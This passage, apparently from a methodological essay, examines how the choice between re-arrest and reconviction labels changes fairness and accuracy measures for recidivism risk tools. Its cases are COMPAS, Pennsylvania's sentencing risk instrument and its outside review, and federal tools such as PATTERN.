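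They recommend that researchers use simulations instead of criminal justice data as a generic test of new methods. Researchers studying COMPAS itself still need the file, and should also investigate its label.

Newer papers still use the labels that come with their data. Joshi (2025), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, trained four models on National Institute of Justice data and tested whether racial gaps in their errors could be due to chance. The paper describes the data as containing "observed recidivism outcomes" and says risk tools forecast whether a prisoner will reoffend and return to prison, which combines two different events. A significance test can rule out chance as the reason for a gap, but not a consistent bias in the label.

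Joshi also treats *no* recidivism as the positive class, so the paper's "false negative rate" is what most audits call the false positive rate. By the usual definition, the models' false positive rate was about 4 to 9 percentage points higher for Black people than for white people. A reader who matched the paper's rates to ProPublica's by name would mistake false positives for false negatives, and vice versa.

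### Replacing the yes-or-no label with time

A two-year label treats an arrest after a week and an arrest after 23 months as the same result. In *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025) instead used the time until re-arrest in the Broward County data. They followed each person until a new arrest, a return to custody for a non-criminal violation, or the end of the records. If either of the last two came first, the person's time was "censored", meaning the researchers knew only that no arrest had happened by then.

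This makes better use of incomplete records. A man assessed in October 2014 whose records end in April 2016 with no arrest would be excluded from a file that requires two years of follow-up, but here he contributes almost eighteen months of information. It also avoids counting someone who went back to jail in the third month as a success for the remaining twenty-one months.

Han and colleagues then compared Black and white defendants within each COMPAS risk category, using a log-rank test. Each time an arrest occurs, the test compares the number of arrests in each group with the number expected if both groups had the same risk. For group d at time t, the expected number is

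E(d, t) = O(t) × N(d, t) / N(t),

where O(t) is the total number of arrests at that time, N(d, t) is the number of people in the group who are still under observation, and N(t) is the number in both groups. If 600 Black and 400 white defendants remain and ten people have an arrest that day, the test expects six of them to be Black. It adds up the differences between actual and expected arrests over the whole period and checks whether the total is larger than chance would produce.

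The test showed no significant racial difference in the medium and high categories. In the low category, the two groups looked similar at first, but Black defendants had new arrests significantly sooner when follow-up lasted more than about seven months. The earlier figures from Flores and colleagues also showed the widest racial gap in arrest rates in the low category.

Few people are arrested in the first months, so the test could miss a real difference before the seven-month mark. The method assumes that, within a risk category, people who return to custody would have had the same risk of arrest as those who stay out. This is doubtful, because someone who stops reporting to a probation officer may also be more likely to offend.

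Han and colleagues suggest that unequal access to housing, jobs and support may explain the late gap, though they have no data on these. More frequent arrests for the same conduct would produce the same curves. Measuring time removes several coding errors, but the outcome being timed is still an arrest. An auditor could repeat the analysis using the time to the first arrest that led to a conviction.

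### People who stay in custody

No coding method can show what a detained person would have done if released. Bao and colleagues note that the label exists only for people a judge released, and that judges rely on information missing from the data, such as details of the case or the presence of relatives in court. Detained people may therefore differ from released people with the same score.

In a hypothetical example, a tool flags 100 people in each of two groups, and 60 people in each group would have a new arrest if everyone were released. Judges detain 50 people in the first group, 40 of whom would have had a new arrest, and 20 in the second, 16 of whom would have had one.

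| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| PPV if everyone went free | 60% | 60% |
| PPV among released people only | 40% | 55% |
| PPV with detained people coded 0 | 20% | 44% |
| PPV with detained people coded 1 | 70% | 64% |

The tool works equally well in both groups, but an audit of released people would find a 15-point gap. Coding detained people as 0 makes the gap larger. The last two rows give the lowest and highest possible PPV for each group. These ranges overlap, so the data cannot establish that the groups differ.

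Most people in pretrial detention are eventually released, and an auditor can start the follow-up period then. But by that time the period the judge was worried about is over, and jail may have changed the person's chance of offending. The problem is worst for tools that judges follow closely, because few people with high scores are then free to be observed. In ProPublica's file, it is hard to tell exactly how the reporters handled people in custody, according to Bao and colleagues.

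### What to document

Another auditor should be able to rebuild both labels from the written record, which needs to include:

- the starting event, the length of the window, the date the records end and the treatment of time in custody;
- the date that places each arrest or conviction in the window, the time allowed for courts to finish, and the number of pending or missing results in each group;
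- the offences, violations, jurisdictions and types of diversion that count;
- the number of people in each group left out because of detention or short follow-up, and the rule for leaving them out;
- the source of the race data, since Bao and colleagues cite a study in which officers recorded the same person's race inconsistently;
- a count of people with each combination of R and C, separately for flagged and unflagged people in every group.

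## Calculating how a change of label moves the error rates

An auditor who has counted every combination of R and C can calculate the error rates under both labels directly. Readers of a published audit often have only the re-arrest figures, but they can still calculate the error rates under reconviction if they know the conviction probability in each group and can assume that it does not depend on the score.

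### From re-arrest to reconviction

We assume that, within each group, courts convict re-arrested people with the same probability, k, whether or not the tool flagged them, though k can differ between groups. We also assume that the auditor dates both labels by arrest, so everyone with C = 1 has R = 1.

Replacing R with C then moves a share 1 − k of the people with a new arrest from label 1 to label 0. Among the people moved, those with a flag change from true positives to false positives, and those without a flag change from false negatives to true negatives.

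The tool still flags the same number of people, but only a share k of the true positives remain, so

PPV on C = k × PPV on R.

The false negative rate does not change, because the true positives and false negatives both shrink to k times their original number. The base rate falls from p to kp.

FPR takes one more step. People with label 0 now make up a share 1 − kp of the group. The flagged people among them are the original false positives, FPR × (1 − p), plus the flagged people with an arrest but no conviction, (1 − k) × p × (1 − FNR). Dividing gives

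FPR on C = [FPR(1 − p) + (1 − k)p(1 − FNR)] / (1 − kp),

with FPR and FNR on the right measured on R.

The FPR on C is a weighted average of two flag rates. Using the error rates on R, the tool flags a share FPR of the people with no new arrest and a share 1 − FNR of the people whose arrest did not lead to a conviction. If the tool is better than chance, the second share is larger, so adding these people to label 0 makes the FPR higher on C than on R, unless every arrest leads to a conviction.

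*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) derives the same results for arrests as an incomplete record of offending. The algebra works whenever one label picks out a random selection of the people who are positive under another. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey of machine-learning methods, calls this assumption "selected completely at random". An auditor needs only the slightly weaker assumption that k is the same for flagged and unflagged people in the same group. Conviction can depend on the offence, the court or the lawyer as long as this holds.

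The problem also arises in biology, where an experiment can confirm that a protein has a certain function but a failed experiment does not rule the function out. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, explain why the FNR needs no correction in such cases. The confirmed positives are a representative sample of all positives, so a classifier's FNR among them is a good estimate of its overall FNR. There is no similar sample of true negatives, so the FPR needs correcting.

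### Two groups, two labels

The table applies the formulas to two groups of 1,000 people. Courts convict 50% of re-arrested people in Group 1 and 70% in Group 2.

| | Group 1, R | Group 1, C | Group 2, R | Group 2, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, label 1 | 350 | 175 | 220 | 154 |
| Flagged, label 0 | 200 | 375 | 132 | 198 |
| Not flagged, label 1 | 150 | 75 | 180 | 126 |
| Not flagged, label 0 | 300 | 375 | 468 | 522 |
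| Base rate | 50% | 25% | 40% | 28% |
| PPV | 63.6% | 31.8% | 62.5% | 43.8% |
| FPR | 40% | 50% | 22% | 27.5% |
| FNR | 30% | 30% | 45% | 45% |
| AUC | 0.650 | 0.600 | 0.665 | 0.638 |

On R, the tool comes close to predictive parity, with a PPV gap of about one percentage point. On C, PPV is 12 points lower in Group 1 than in Group 2. The group with the higher base rate on R has the lower base rate on C.

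AUC falls in both groups because the tool cannot distinguish people whose arrests led to conviction from people whose arrests did not. If w is the share of people labeled 0 under C who have a new arrest, AUC on C equals (1 − w) × AUC on R + w/2. In Group 1, w is 250 out of 750, or one third.

If the conviction probabilities were reversed, with 70% in Group 1 and 50% in Group 2, PPV on C would be 44.5% in Group 1 and 31.3% in Group 2. The same re-arrest table can therefore lead to opposite conclusions on C, depending on which group's arrests more often end in conviction.

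The FPR gap is more stable. It is 18 points on R, 22.5 points with the first pair of conviction probabilities and 16.7 points with the second, and Group 1 has the higher rate each time. As k falls from 1 towards 0, FPR rises from its value on R towards the share of the whole group that the tool flags. FPR therefore stays between 40% and 55% for Group 1 and between 22% and 35.2% for Group 2. These ranges do not overlap, so no conviction probabilities could reverse the order.

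The same is true of COMPAS in ProPublica's table. FPR on C would be between 45% and 59% for Black defendants and between 23% and 35% for white defendants. If k does not depend on the score, ProPublica's main finding would therefore keep the same direction when the label is reconviction, whatever the conviction probabilities in Broward County. Northpointe's defence is more sensitive to those probabilities. PPV on R was 63% for Black and 59% for white defendants, so the PPV gap would reverse if k for Black defendants were less than about 94% of k for white defendants. Some of the California ratios in the section on convictions were lower than that, and the San Francisco ratio was much higher.

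If k is equal in both groups, the ratio between their PPVs is the same on R and C, so a tool with predictive parity on one label has it on the other. The same holds for calibration, because the reconviction rate at each score is the re-arrest rate multiplied by k. Error-rate balance on one label does not guarantee it on the other. For example, a tool might have an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 30% on R in two groups with re-arrest rates of 50% and 30%. If courts convict 60% of re-arrested people in both groups, FPR on C is 34% in the first group and 27% in the second. FPR rises more in the first group because a larger share of its members were re-arrested, so a larger share move to label 0.

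A label with equal base rates would not necessarily settle the dispute. In Chouldechova's equation, unequal base rates are the source of the conflict between measures, but equal base rates only make it possible for all the measures to agree. In the example, conviction probabilities of 50% and 62.5% give both groups a base rate of 25% on C, yet PPV is 32% and 39% and FPR is 50% and 29%.

### Adding offences

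The same reasoning connects R to O. Assume for now that police never arrest anyone who has not reoffended, and that the arrest probability, r, does not depend on the score within a group. R is then a random selection of reoffenders, and

PPV on O = PPV on R / r.

FNR is the same on all three labels. PPV on C is r × k × PPV on O, so for two groups

PPV₁ on C / PPV₂ on C = (PPV₁ on O / PPV₂ on O) × (r₁k₁ / r₂k₂).

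For R, the last factor is just r₁ / r₂.

Suppose police catch 90% of reoffenders in Group 1 and 75% in Group 2. These figures are invented, because real values depend on the offence and the place. The table gives the resulting PPV on each label for several pairs of conviction probabilities.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 1 ÷ Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | 70.7% | 83.3% | 0.85 |
| R | 63.6% | 62.5% | 1.02 |
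| C, with k of 50% and 60% | 31.8% | 37.5% | 0.85 |
| C, with k of 50% and 70% | 31.8% | 43.8% | 0.73 |
| C, with k of 60% and 60% | 38.2% | 37.5% | 1.02 |
| C, with k of 70% and 50% | 44.5% | 31.3% | 1.43 |

The groups are near parity on R but differ by almost 13 points in reoffending. Flagged people in Group 1 reoffend less often than flagged people in Group 2, but police catch more of them. Zilka and colleagues warn that a tool can look unbiased for this reason. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai write that COMPAS is biased as a measure of reoffence but not as a measure of re-arrest. Under the assumptions here, that follows if police catch a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones. If r is equal for both groups, parity on R implies parity on O. If police catch a smaller share of Black reoffenders, as the incident data suggest for some assaults and robberies, the bias is in the opposite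 direction.

Convictions correct the arrest bias in the PPV ratio only when r₁k₁ = r₂k₂, so the gap in k must offset the gap in r. If r is 90% and 75% in the two groups, the conviction probabilities must be in the ratio 5 to 6, such as 50% and 60%. C keeps all of the arrest bias if k is equal in both groups, and adds to it if k is higher in the group that police catch more often.

A gap in the right direction can also be too large. If the conviction probabilities are 50% and 70%, C makes the PPV ratio 14% too low, whereas R made it 20% too high. C is proportionally closer to the truth than R only if k₁ / k₂ is between (r₂ / r₁)² and 1. Here that range is 0.69 to 1 and k₁ / k₂ is 0.71, so C is only slightly closer.

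Whether the gaps offset each other depends on why r is higher in Group 1. If officers arrest people there on weaker evidence, k is probably lower. If officers instead search more people in Group 1 and find drugs, the evidence is strong, so conviction would be at least as likely as in Group 2 and C would not correct for the higher r.

### Ratios and percentage points

Even when the ratio between the groups' PPVs is correct on C, the difference between them is too small. With conviction probabilities of 50% and 60%, each PPV on C is 45% of its true value, so the gap is about 6 points, compared with almost 13 on O. An auditor who regarded any gap above 10 points as unfair would pass the tool on C and fail it on O. The FPRs are also wrong, at 50% and 29% on C compared with 36% and 13% on O.

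Medical researchers have the same problem when a questionnaire misses some patients who have recovered. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* (Cappelleri and Chambers, 2021) gives an example in which 80% of treated patients and 40% of untreated patients respond. If the questionnaire misses the same share of responders in both groups and never counts a non-responder as a responder, the ratio of the measured response rates stays at 2, but the 40-point difference between them shrinks by the share missed.

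The ratio is no longer reliable once detection rates differ between groups. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* simulated studies that detected 97.5% of cases among vaccinated people and 92.5% among unvaccinated people. The estimated odds ratio was typically 9% too high, and when the two detection rates were swapped, it was 4% too low. A difference of five percentage points in r could bias an audit similarly, although the size of the error would depend on the measure.

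### Can the records reveal r?

Under the same assumptions, re-arrest data give a minimum for r. At most 100% of the people in a score category reoffend, so the category's arrest rate cannot exceed r. In the analysis by Flores and colleagues, 75% of Black and 73% of white defendants in the highest COMPAS category had a new arrest, so r would have to be at least that high for each group.

To get an exact value of r, the auditor needs a further assumption, such as that the riskiest people in each group are certain to reoffend, which makes their arrest rate equal to r. In a 2020 paper, Fogliato and colleagues applied this assumption to the COMPAS data with four statistical models and estimated that police miss 12% to 18% of white reoffenders and 7% to 12% of Black reoffenders. When they assumed instead that a person's characteristics determine with certainty whether they reoffend, the estimates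 rose to about 55% and 43%. This stronger assumption implies an r of about 45% for white defendants, well below the minimum of 73%, so it cannot hold alongside the others. The researchers attribute the results to unrealistic assumptions and models that predict poorly. An auditor therefore has to get r from outside the file or do without an exact value.

### When the chance of conviction rises with the score

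The formulas above fail if courts convict re-arrested people who were flagged more often than those in the same group who were not. Suppose the overall conviction probability after re-arrest in Group 1 is still 50%, but it is 56% for flagged people and 36% for unflagged people. Courts then convict 196 flagged and 54 unflagged people, instead of 175 and 75.

| Group 1 | R | C, same k for everyone | C, higher k for flagged people |
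|---|---|---|---|
| PPV | 63.6% | 31.8% | 35.6% |
| FPR | 40% | 50% | 47.2% |
| FNR | 30% | 30% | 21.6% |
| AUC | 0.650 | 0.600 | 0.656 |

All four measures look better than they would with a constant k, and AUC is slightly higher than on R. An auditor might conclude that the tool is good at predicting proven crime, when it is partly predicting how courts treat people with long records. If this happened only in Group 1, it would also distort the comparison with Group 2. The PPV gap would shrink from 12 points to 8, while the FNR gap would grow from 15 points to 23.

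Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, describes the same pattern for classifiers in general. Errors in the outcome data usually make a classifier look less accurate than it is if they are independent of the classifier's own errors, but they can make it look more accurate if the two tend to occur on the same cases. In one of Foody's simulations, a classifier no better than a coin toss scored fairly high on a popular accuracy measure because the outcome data were wrong about many of the same cases.

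The most likely link between scores and convictions is a person's criminal record. *Prior Offense Record as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* found that a record contributed to further convictions both directly and through its effect on access to bail and a private lawyer. *Whose decision is it anyway?* found a more mixed pattern in data from an urban prosecutor's office. Defendants with more previous cases were generally less likely to have the current one dismissed, but dismissal was more likely for those who had avoided conviction in a larger share of their previous cases. A tool that counts arrests might give the same score to two men with ten arrests each, even if one has eight convictions and the other has one. Differences in k between people with the same score do not affect the formulas. A problem arises only if k is higher, on average, among people with a flag.

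The earlier comparison of conviction rates for flagged and unflagged people also tests this assumption. An equivalent test is whether FNR is about the same on R and C in each group. The test is weak in small samples. With 350 flagged and 150 unflagged people and a k of 50%, their conviction rates could easily differ by nine percentage points by chance.

### When the chance of arrest rises with the score

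The arrest probability can depend on the score too, and the auditor cannot test this with court records. Suppose a tool scores people in two neighbourhoods, and half of those scored in each will reoffend. Police arrest 80% of reoffenders in the first neighbourhood and 40% in the second, so the re-arrest rates are 40% and 20%. A tool that flags everyone in the first neighbourhood and nobody in the second would predict R better than chance, but not O, because flagged and unflagged people reoffend equally often.

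*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that this can happen when a developer adds information to a tool. In the paper's simulations, a complex model always predicted arrest better than a simple one, but under some conditions the simple model predicted offending better. A developer who keeps every variable that improves accuracy on R may therefore make the tool worse at predicting offending. Dividing PPV by a single r for each group would not reveal the problem.

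Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, instead assume that the tool flags hidden recidivists at the same rate as everyone else with label 0. With no false arrests, FPR is then the same on R and O, but FNR differs. If police catch 90% of reoffenders in Group 1, and the tool flags 70% of those caught and 40% of those missed, FNR rises from 30% on R to 33% on O. In Group 2, where police catch 75%, it rises from 45% to 53%. Wang and colleagues conclude that a tool with equal error rates across groups on a faulty label will generally have unequal rates on the true outcome, and that the gap is proportional to the difference in labelling errors between the groups.

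Hidden recidivists probably fall somewhere between the two assumptions. They are likely to resemble other reoffenders in age and habits, but some may have short records because they are good at avoiding arrest. An auditor cannot count how many of them the tool flagged, because police never caught them. For the change from R to C, an auditor can count how many people with an arrest and no conviction the tool flagged. In Group 1, a share near 70% would support the formulas in this section, and a share near 40% would support Wang and colleagues' version.

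### When police arrest people who did not reoffend

Wrongful arrests add a second term to the PPV formula. Let e be the chance that police arrest someone in the window who has not reoffended, and assume that it does not depend on the score. Then

PPV on R = r × PPV on O + e × (1 − PPV on O),

which rearranges to

PPV on O = (PPV on R − e) / (r − e).

With r at 90% and e at 10%, PPV on O in Group 1 is 67.0% instead of 70.7%. FNR on R also no longer matches FNR on O. Jain and colleagues show that the share of labelled positives a classifier identifies becomes a weighted average of the shares it identifies among the label's true and false positives. If a tool flags 70% of reoffenders and 20% of other people, and one arrest in ten is wrongful, it flags 65% of the people with R = 1. Its FNR is therefore 35% on R, compared with 30% on O.

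These errors matter most where the true rate is low. Cappelleri and Chambers reanalysed a drug trial in which a questionnaire wrongly counted 12% of non-responders as responders. Correcting for this, and for a few missed responders, reduced the response rate from 48% to 43% in the treated group and from 14% to 2% in the placebo group. The ratio of the treated rate to the placebo rate rose from 3.5 to about 19. Wrongful arrests could similarly make up a large share of re-arrests among people with low risk scores, few of whom reoffend.

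Using reconviction (C) as the label solves the problem if courts never convict the innocent and are equally likely to convict guilty people in both groups. But the auditor cannot establish from the records that courts met these conditions. Suppose a tool flags 100 people in each of two groups. In the first group, 55 are re-arrested and 36 are reconvicted. In the second, 47 are re-arrested and 36 are reconvicted. PPV differs by eight percentage points when the label is re-arrest (R) and is the same for both groups when the label is C.

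One explanation is that in each group, 60 flagged people reoffended and police caught 45 of them. Police also arrested ten innocent people in the first group and two in the second, and courts convicted 36 of the guilty in each group and none of the innocent. In that case, C correctly shows that the groups are equal. Another explanation is that police arrested nobody wrongly and caught 75% of reoffenders in both groups, so about 73 flagged people reoffended in the first group and 63 in the second, but cases in the first group were harder to prove. In that case, R correctly shows that the groups differ. The counts of arrests and convictions fit both explanations equally well, but prosecutors' recorded reasons for dropping cases may make one more likely.

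## Comparing real audits and tools that used different labels

Pennsylvania's sentencing commission changed the label behind its risk tool but kept studying the same people, so its records offer a partial test of how much the label matters. A 2010 law ordered the Commission to adopt a tool to help judges choose sentences, and the Commission published five proposals between 2015 and 2019. The 2018 and 2019 proposals both relied on a three-year follow-up study of 131,055 people sentenced from 2004 to 2006.

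### How Pennsylvania's label changed

The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed 7th Edition Sentencing Guidelines, Amendment 4; Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2017) based its recidivism rates on arrests from the state court system's files. The Commission was already reworking the data to remove arrests dismissed by the minor courts, which hold preliminary hearings. This would have produced a label partway between re-arrest (R) and reconviction (C). A man arrested for assault would have had label 0 if his case was dismissed at the preliminary hearing, but label 1 if it was dismissed a month later.

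The next version, the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (April 2018), counted as recidivism a new arrest for a felony or misdemeanour, or a return to state prison for a technical violation of supervision. A separate scale for crimes against a person, such as assault, counted only new arrests for those crimes.

By July 2019, the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019) counted a new arrest as recidivism only if it led to a conviction, and no longer counted technical violations. The Commission probably made this change in its November 2018 version, since the 2019 text lists its differences from that version and the label is not among them. WITF's news report *Algorithm to reform criminal sentencing in Pa. faces deluge of criticism* (December 2018) also gives the November version an accuracy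 of 85%, which matches one of the figures the Commission published in 2019.

Dropping technical violations removed a problem unrelated to arrests. Under the 2018 definition, people who had been in state prison could count as recidivists if they were sent back for breaking a rule, such as missing an appointment. Someone on county probation who did the same thing would have been labeled 0, because only people who have been in state prison can be returned there. If courts imprison people in one group more often than similar people in another, more people in the first group can be counted as recidivists this way.

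### Why the rate for crimes against a person fell

In the 2018 proposal, 11% of people had a new arrest for a crime against a person within three years. In 2019 the Commission put the recidivism rate for these crimes at slightly under 5% and did not explain why it was lower.

The two figures appear to describe the same cohort, so a decline in violence would not explain the difference. If only the label changed, fewer than 45% of those with a new arrest for a crime against a person were convicted of one. That is low compared with national figures. Among people released from prison in 2008, the share with a new conviction after two years was 66% of the share with a new arrest. At that ratio, Pennsylvania's 11% would fall to about 7%, a reduction equal to roughly three-fifths of the actual fall.

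Plea bargaining could account for much of the rest. The national figure counts a conviction for any offence, but a label for crimes against a person presumably counts only convictions for those crimes. If a man arrested for assault pleads guilty to disorderly conduct, he is a recidivist under a general reconviction label but not under the narrower one. Assaults may also be harder to prove than other offences, since the case often depends on one witness.

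The Commission may also have shortened the list of offences that count as crimes against a person, or used a different subset of the cohort. Either change could have lowered the rate even without the switch from arrests to convictions. The 2018 list is broad enough to include simple assault, but the 2019 text has no list to compare it with, because the Commission was abandoning the scale. The change of label very likely explains more than half of the fall and could explain all of it, but the exact share cannot be calculated from the published figures.

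The scale had already failed with the arrest label, before the lower rate was a factor. In 2018, the Commission found that too many of the people flagged as high risk had no new arrest for a crime against a person. It kept the low-risk category, in which 96% of people had no such arrest. But 89% of the whole cohort had none, so the category was only seven percentage points more accurate than a guess that nobody would be arrested for such a crime.

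### Convictions as an input and as a label

A risk tool can use convictions as an input, as when a person gets more points for a longer record, or as the label that developers use to build and check the tool. The two uses are easy to confuse in accounts of the Pennsylvania tool.

If a woman has six past arrests and one past conviction, her score falls when developers count convictions instead of arrests as an input. If they instead change the label from re-arrest to reconviction, her score on an existing tool stays the same, but a new arrest that ends in a dismissal no longer counts as recidivism.

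Pennsylvania's tool used convictions as inputs before it used them as its label. The April 2018 version still had re-arrest as its label, but its inputs already included the number and type of past convictions. The other inputs were age, gender, the current offence, whether the person had several current convictions, and juvenile adjudications, which are a juvenile court's findings of guilt.

The Pennsylvania Code lists "using convictions rather than arrests" among the steps the Commission took to reduce the tool's racial impact, but the phrase is ambiguous. It directly follows a statement that the Commission left out race, as well as county, which many commentators saw as a proxy for race. Both are inputs, so the phrase may refer to past convictions, but it would describe the outcome label equally well.

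Using convictions as both an input and the outcome label can make a tool look more accurate than it is. In a county whose prosecutors drop fewer weak cases, people will have both higher scores and more reconvictions, even if the tool doesn't use county as an input.

Pennsylvania's rule that diversion can count as a conviction also affects a person's record and the outcome. The 2019 proposal named Accelerated Rehabilitative Disposition, a pretrial programme, among the programmes that count. The Code in force in November 2024 does not name it, but its list of programmes is not exhaustive.

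### The Carnegie Mellon review

In December 2018 the Commission asked Carnegie Mellon University for an outside review, which a team of master's students delivered in May 2019. The students found that the general scale performed moderately well overall and compared favourably with other widely used tools. But 48% of the people it classed as high risk had no new conviction within three years, while 16% of those it classed as low risk did. The team recommended using the tool only to identify people at low risk.

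The Commission replied that the review had looked at errors in only one direction, among people with the same prediction. The Commission also published the counts behind the figures.

| | New conviction | No new conviction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 11,947 | 10,967 | 22,914 |
| Low risk | 3,507 | 19,431 | 22,938 |
| Total | 15,454 | 30,398 | 45,852 |

The tool rated 77% of the people with a new conviction as high risk and 64% of those without one as low risk. The Commission argued that this disproved the charge that the tool was no better than a coin toss. In fairness-audit terms, the students had reported PPV (52%) and the Commission had answered with FNR (23%) and FPR (36%). Both sets of figures come from the same table, much as they did in the COMPAS dispute.

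The Commission was right about the coin toss. About a third of the people in the table had a new conviction, so a tool that flagged people at random would be wrong about two-thirds of those it flagged, compared with the 48% error rate here. Whether 48% is good enough also depends on what happens to people who are flagged, which the comparison with chance doesn't take into account.

The 77% probably covers only people rated low or high risk, not everyone who had a new conviction. The Commission placed about two-thirds of people in a middle category, "typical risk", which has no row in the table. The 45,852 people shown make up 35% of the cohort, close to the combined share in the low and high categories. If 16% of people were high risk and 52% of them had a new conviction, the high-risk category contained only about a quarter of all the people who had a new conviction.

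The review's main figure also depends on the label. The 10,967 predictions counted as wrong include those about people whom police arrested again but courts did not convict. The next table estimates the results on R, assuming that the conviction probability, k, was the same in both rows.

| | C, published counts | R, if k is 80% | R, if k is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 34% | 42% | 48% |
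| High-risk predictions that are wrong | 48% | 35% | 26% |
| FPR | 36% | 30% | 25% |
| FNR | 23% | 23% | 23% |

If k is 70%, counting re-arrests instead of reconvictions reduces the share of wrong predictions from nearly half to about a quarter, even though the tool has flagged the same people. Keeping the arrest label would therefore have made the Commission's tool look more accurate. Critics who quoted the 48% figure could fairly reply that a prediction shouldn't count as correct because of an arrest if the case was dismissed.

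The Commission accepted two of the team's other three recommendations. It dropped the scale for crimes against a person, and it raised the threshold for high risk from 10 points to 12 on an 18-point scale, which reduced the high-risk category from about 16% of people to about 4%. The higher threshold should raise PPV, but because a third of the cohort had a new conviction, a category containing 4% of people can include at most about one in eight of those reconvicted. If only a high-risk score counts as a flag, FNR is therefore at least 88%.

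### Gender and race under the new label

The Commission rejected the recommendation to remove gender, which adds one point to every man's score. At the 2018 hearings, Nyssa Taylor, a lawyer for the ACLU of Pennsylvania, had called this use of gender unconstitutional discrimination. The Commission answered that 35% of men and 26% of women had a new conviction. If the point were removed and the thresholds lowered to match, men's categories would not change, but the share of women classed as high risk would rise from 7.9% to 14.0%, and the share classed as low risk would fall from 30.5% to 17.3%.

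This fairness argument depends entirely on the label. If police and prosecutors treat women more leniently than men for the same conduct, the true gap in reoffending is smaller than nine points, and a tool that subtracts a point for being a woman includes that leniency in its scores. If they do not, removing the point would overstate women's risk.

The Commission reported its findings on race in the Pennsylvania Code without giving figures. It found that accuracy was similar across races and that any difference favoured Black people, because the tool moderately underestimated their risk of being convicted again.

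The AI Now Institute (2019), a research group that studies the social effects of AI, objected that accurately predicting recidivism, as the Commission defined it, did not address the concern that the tool would reproduce existing disparities. The objection is strong here because the Commission's finding concerns reconviction. A higher reconviction rate among Black people at the same score would mean that the tool was too lenient toward them only if they reoffended more often. The rate could also be higher because police caught more of those who reoffended, or because courts convicted more of those arrested.

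The objection also does not show that the tool was too harsh. Showing that C overstates Black people's reoffending would require evidence about arrest and conviction probabilities in Pennsylvania, and the evidence from other places is mixed.

### What happened after adoption

The Commission approved the tool by seven votes to two in September 2019, according to WITF's *New risk analysis approved for use by Pennsylvania judges* (2019). The state bar association's delegates had unanimously called for its rejection. Under the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument standards*, six months of training for judges and practitioners began in January 2020, and courts had to start using the tool that July.

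In the final version, the judge sees no score or risk category. If a person's score is low or high, the sentencing form only carries a note recommending that the judge obtain more information, such as a report on the person's needs. The Commission rejects any use of the tool to increase punishment. A false positive should therefore harm someone much less than it would under a policy of longer sentences for everyone flagged, although a judge who obtains a fuller report may still react badly to its contents.

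*Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports interviews with 23 Pennsylvania judges and other criminal justice officials. It says that judges overwhelmingly ignored a recidivism risk tool and described it as useless or a waste of time. This would make a later audit easier to interpret, because a score that judges ignore can't contribute to the outcome it predicted.

The Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument methodology* requires the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing to publish an analysis of sentencing patterns and racial impact after the tool's first year of use, and to validate the tool again every three years. The first two of these validations would fall in about 2023 and 2026. The Commission's website still presents the 2020 tool as current but lists no research on it after 2019. The cohort used to build the tool dates from about twenty years ago, and the probabilities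 of arrest and conviction may both have changed since.

### Two federal tools and the arrest label

In *Risk, Race, & Recidivism* (2016), Skeem and Lowenkamp tested the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, the tool that federal probation officers use, on 34,794 federal offenders. They used future arrest as the label. The tool strongly predicted arrest for both Black and white people, and people with the same score had essentially the same probability of arrest in both groups.

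Black offenders nevertheless had higher scores on average, by 0.34 standard deviations. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, a randomly chosen Black offender would score higher than a randomly chosen white one about 60% of the time. The difference grows at the top of the scale, where a threshold that flagged 16% of white offenders would flag about 25% of Black offenders. A tool can therefore be calibrated for arrest and still expose a larger share of Black people to the consequences of a high score.

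The finding about calibration also holds for convictions if k is the same for Black and white people with the same score, and for offending if r is the same for them. Skeem and Lowenkamp's main test compares scores with arrests, so it cannot be used to check either condition.

The second tool, PATTERN, estimates the risk that someone leaving federal prison will reoffend. The First Step Act of 2018 required the government to develop it. Its general scales count a new arrest or a return to federal prison within three years as reoffending. A 2024 revalidation from the Office of Justice Programs found that PATTERN remained accurate across five racial and ethnic groups, but that the general scales overpredicted risk for Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people, among both men and women.

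Overprediction on an arrest label means that people in these groups were rearrested or returned to prison less often than their scores implied. If police catch a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones, as the marijuana figures suggest for drugs, Black people's arrest rate overstates their reoffending relative to white people's, and PATTERN overpredicts their reoffending by even more than the revalidation found. If police catch a smaller share of Black reoffenders, as they seem to for some robberies and assaults, PATTERN overpredicts their reoffending by less than the revalidation found, or possibly not at all.

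The same reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion for Pennsylvania, whose sentencing tool underestimated Black people's risk of reconviction. If Black people who reoffend are more likely than others to be arrested or convicted, the tool underestimated their risk of reoffending by less than the audit suggests, and may even have overestimated it. Someone who suspects that the records exaggerate Black offending therefore has reason to doubt the direction of Pennsylvania's result but can still trust the direction of PATTERN's.

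### The same label with different rates

A second Carnegie Mellon project for the Commission shows how much two studies can differ even when both count reconviction. *Prior Record Score, Disparate Impact, & Recidivism in Pennsylvania* (Chen, Gunathilake and colleagues, 2022) examines the score for past convictions that Pennsylvania's sentencing guidelines use alongside the seriousness of the offence. The Commission had set the score's categories by professional judgement and wanted to know whether they were predictive. The students used 1.2 million sentencing records for about 786,000 people from 2001 to 2019.

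The average reconviction rate within three years was 18.8%. The rate for the risk tool's cohort was 33%, for the same state, commission and number of years. This 14-point gap is not far short of the 20-point gap between re-arrest and reconviction at two years in the national figures for people released in 2008.

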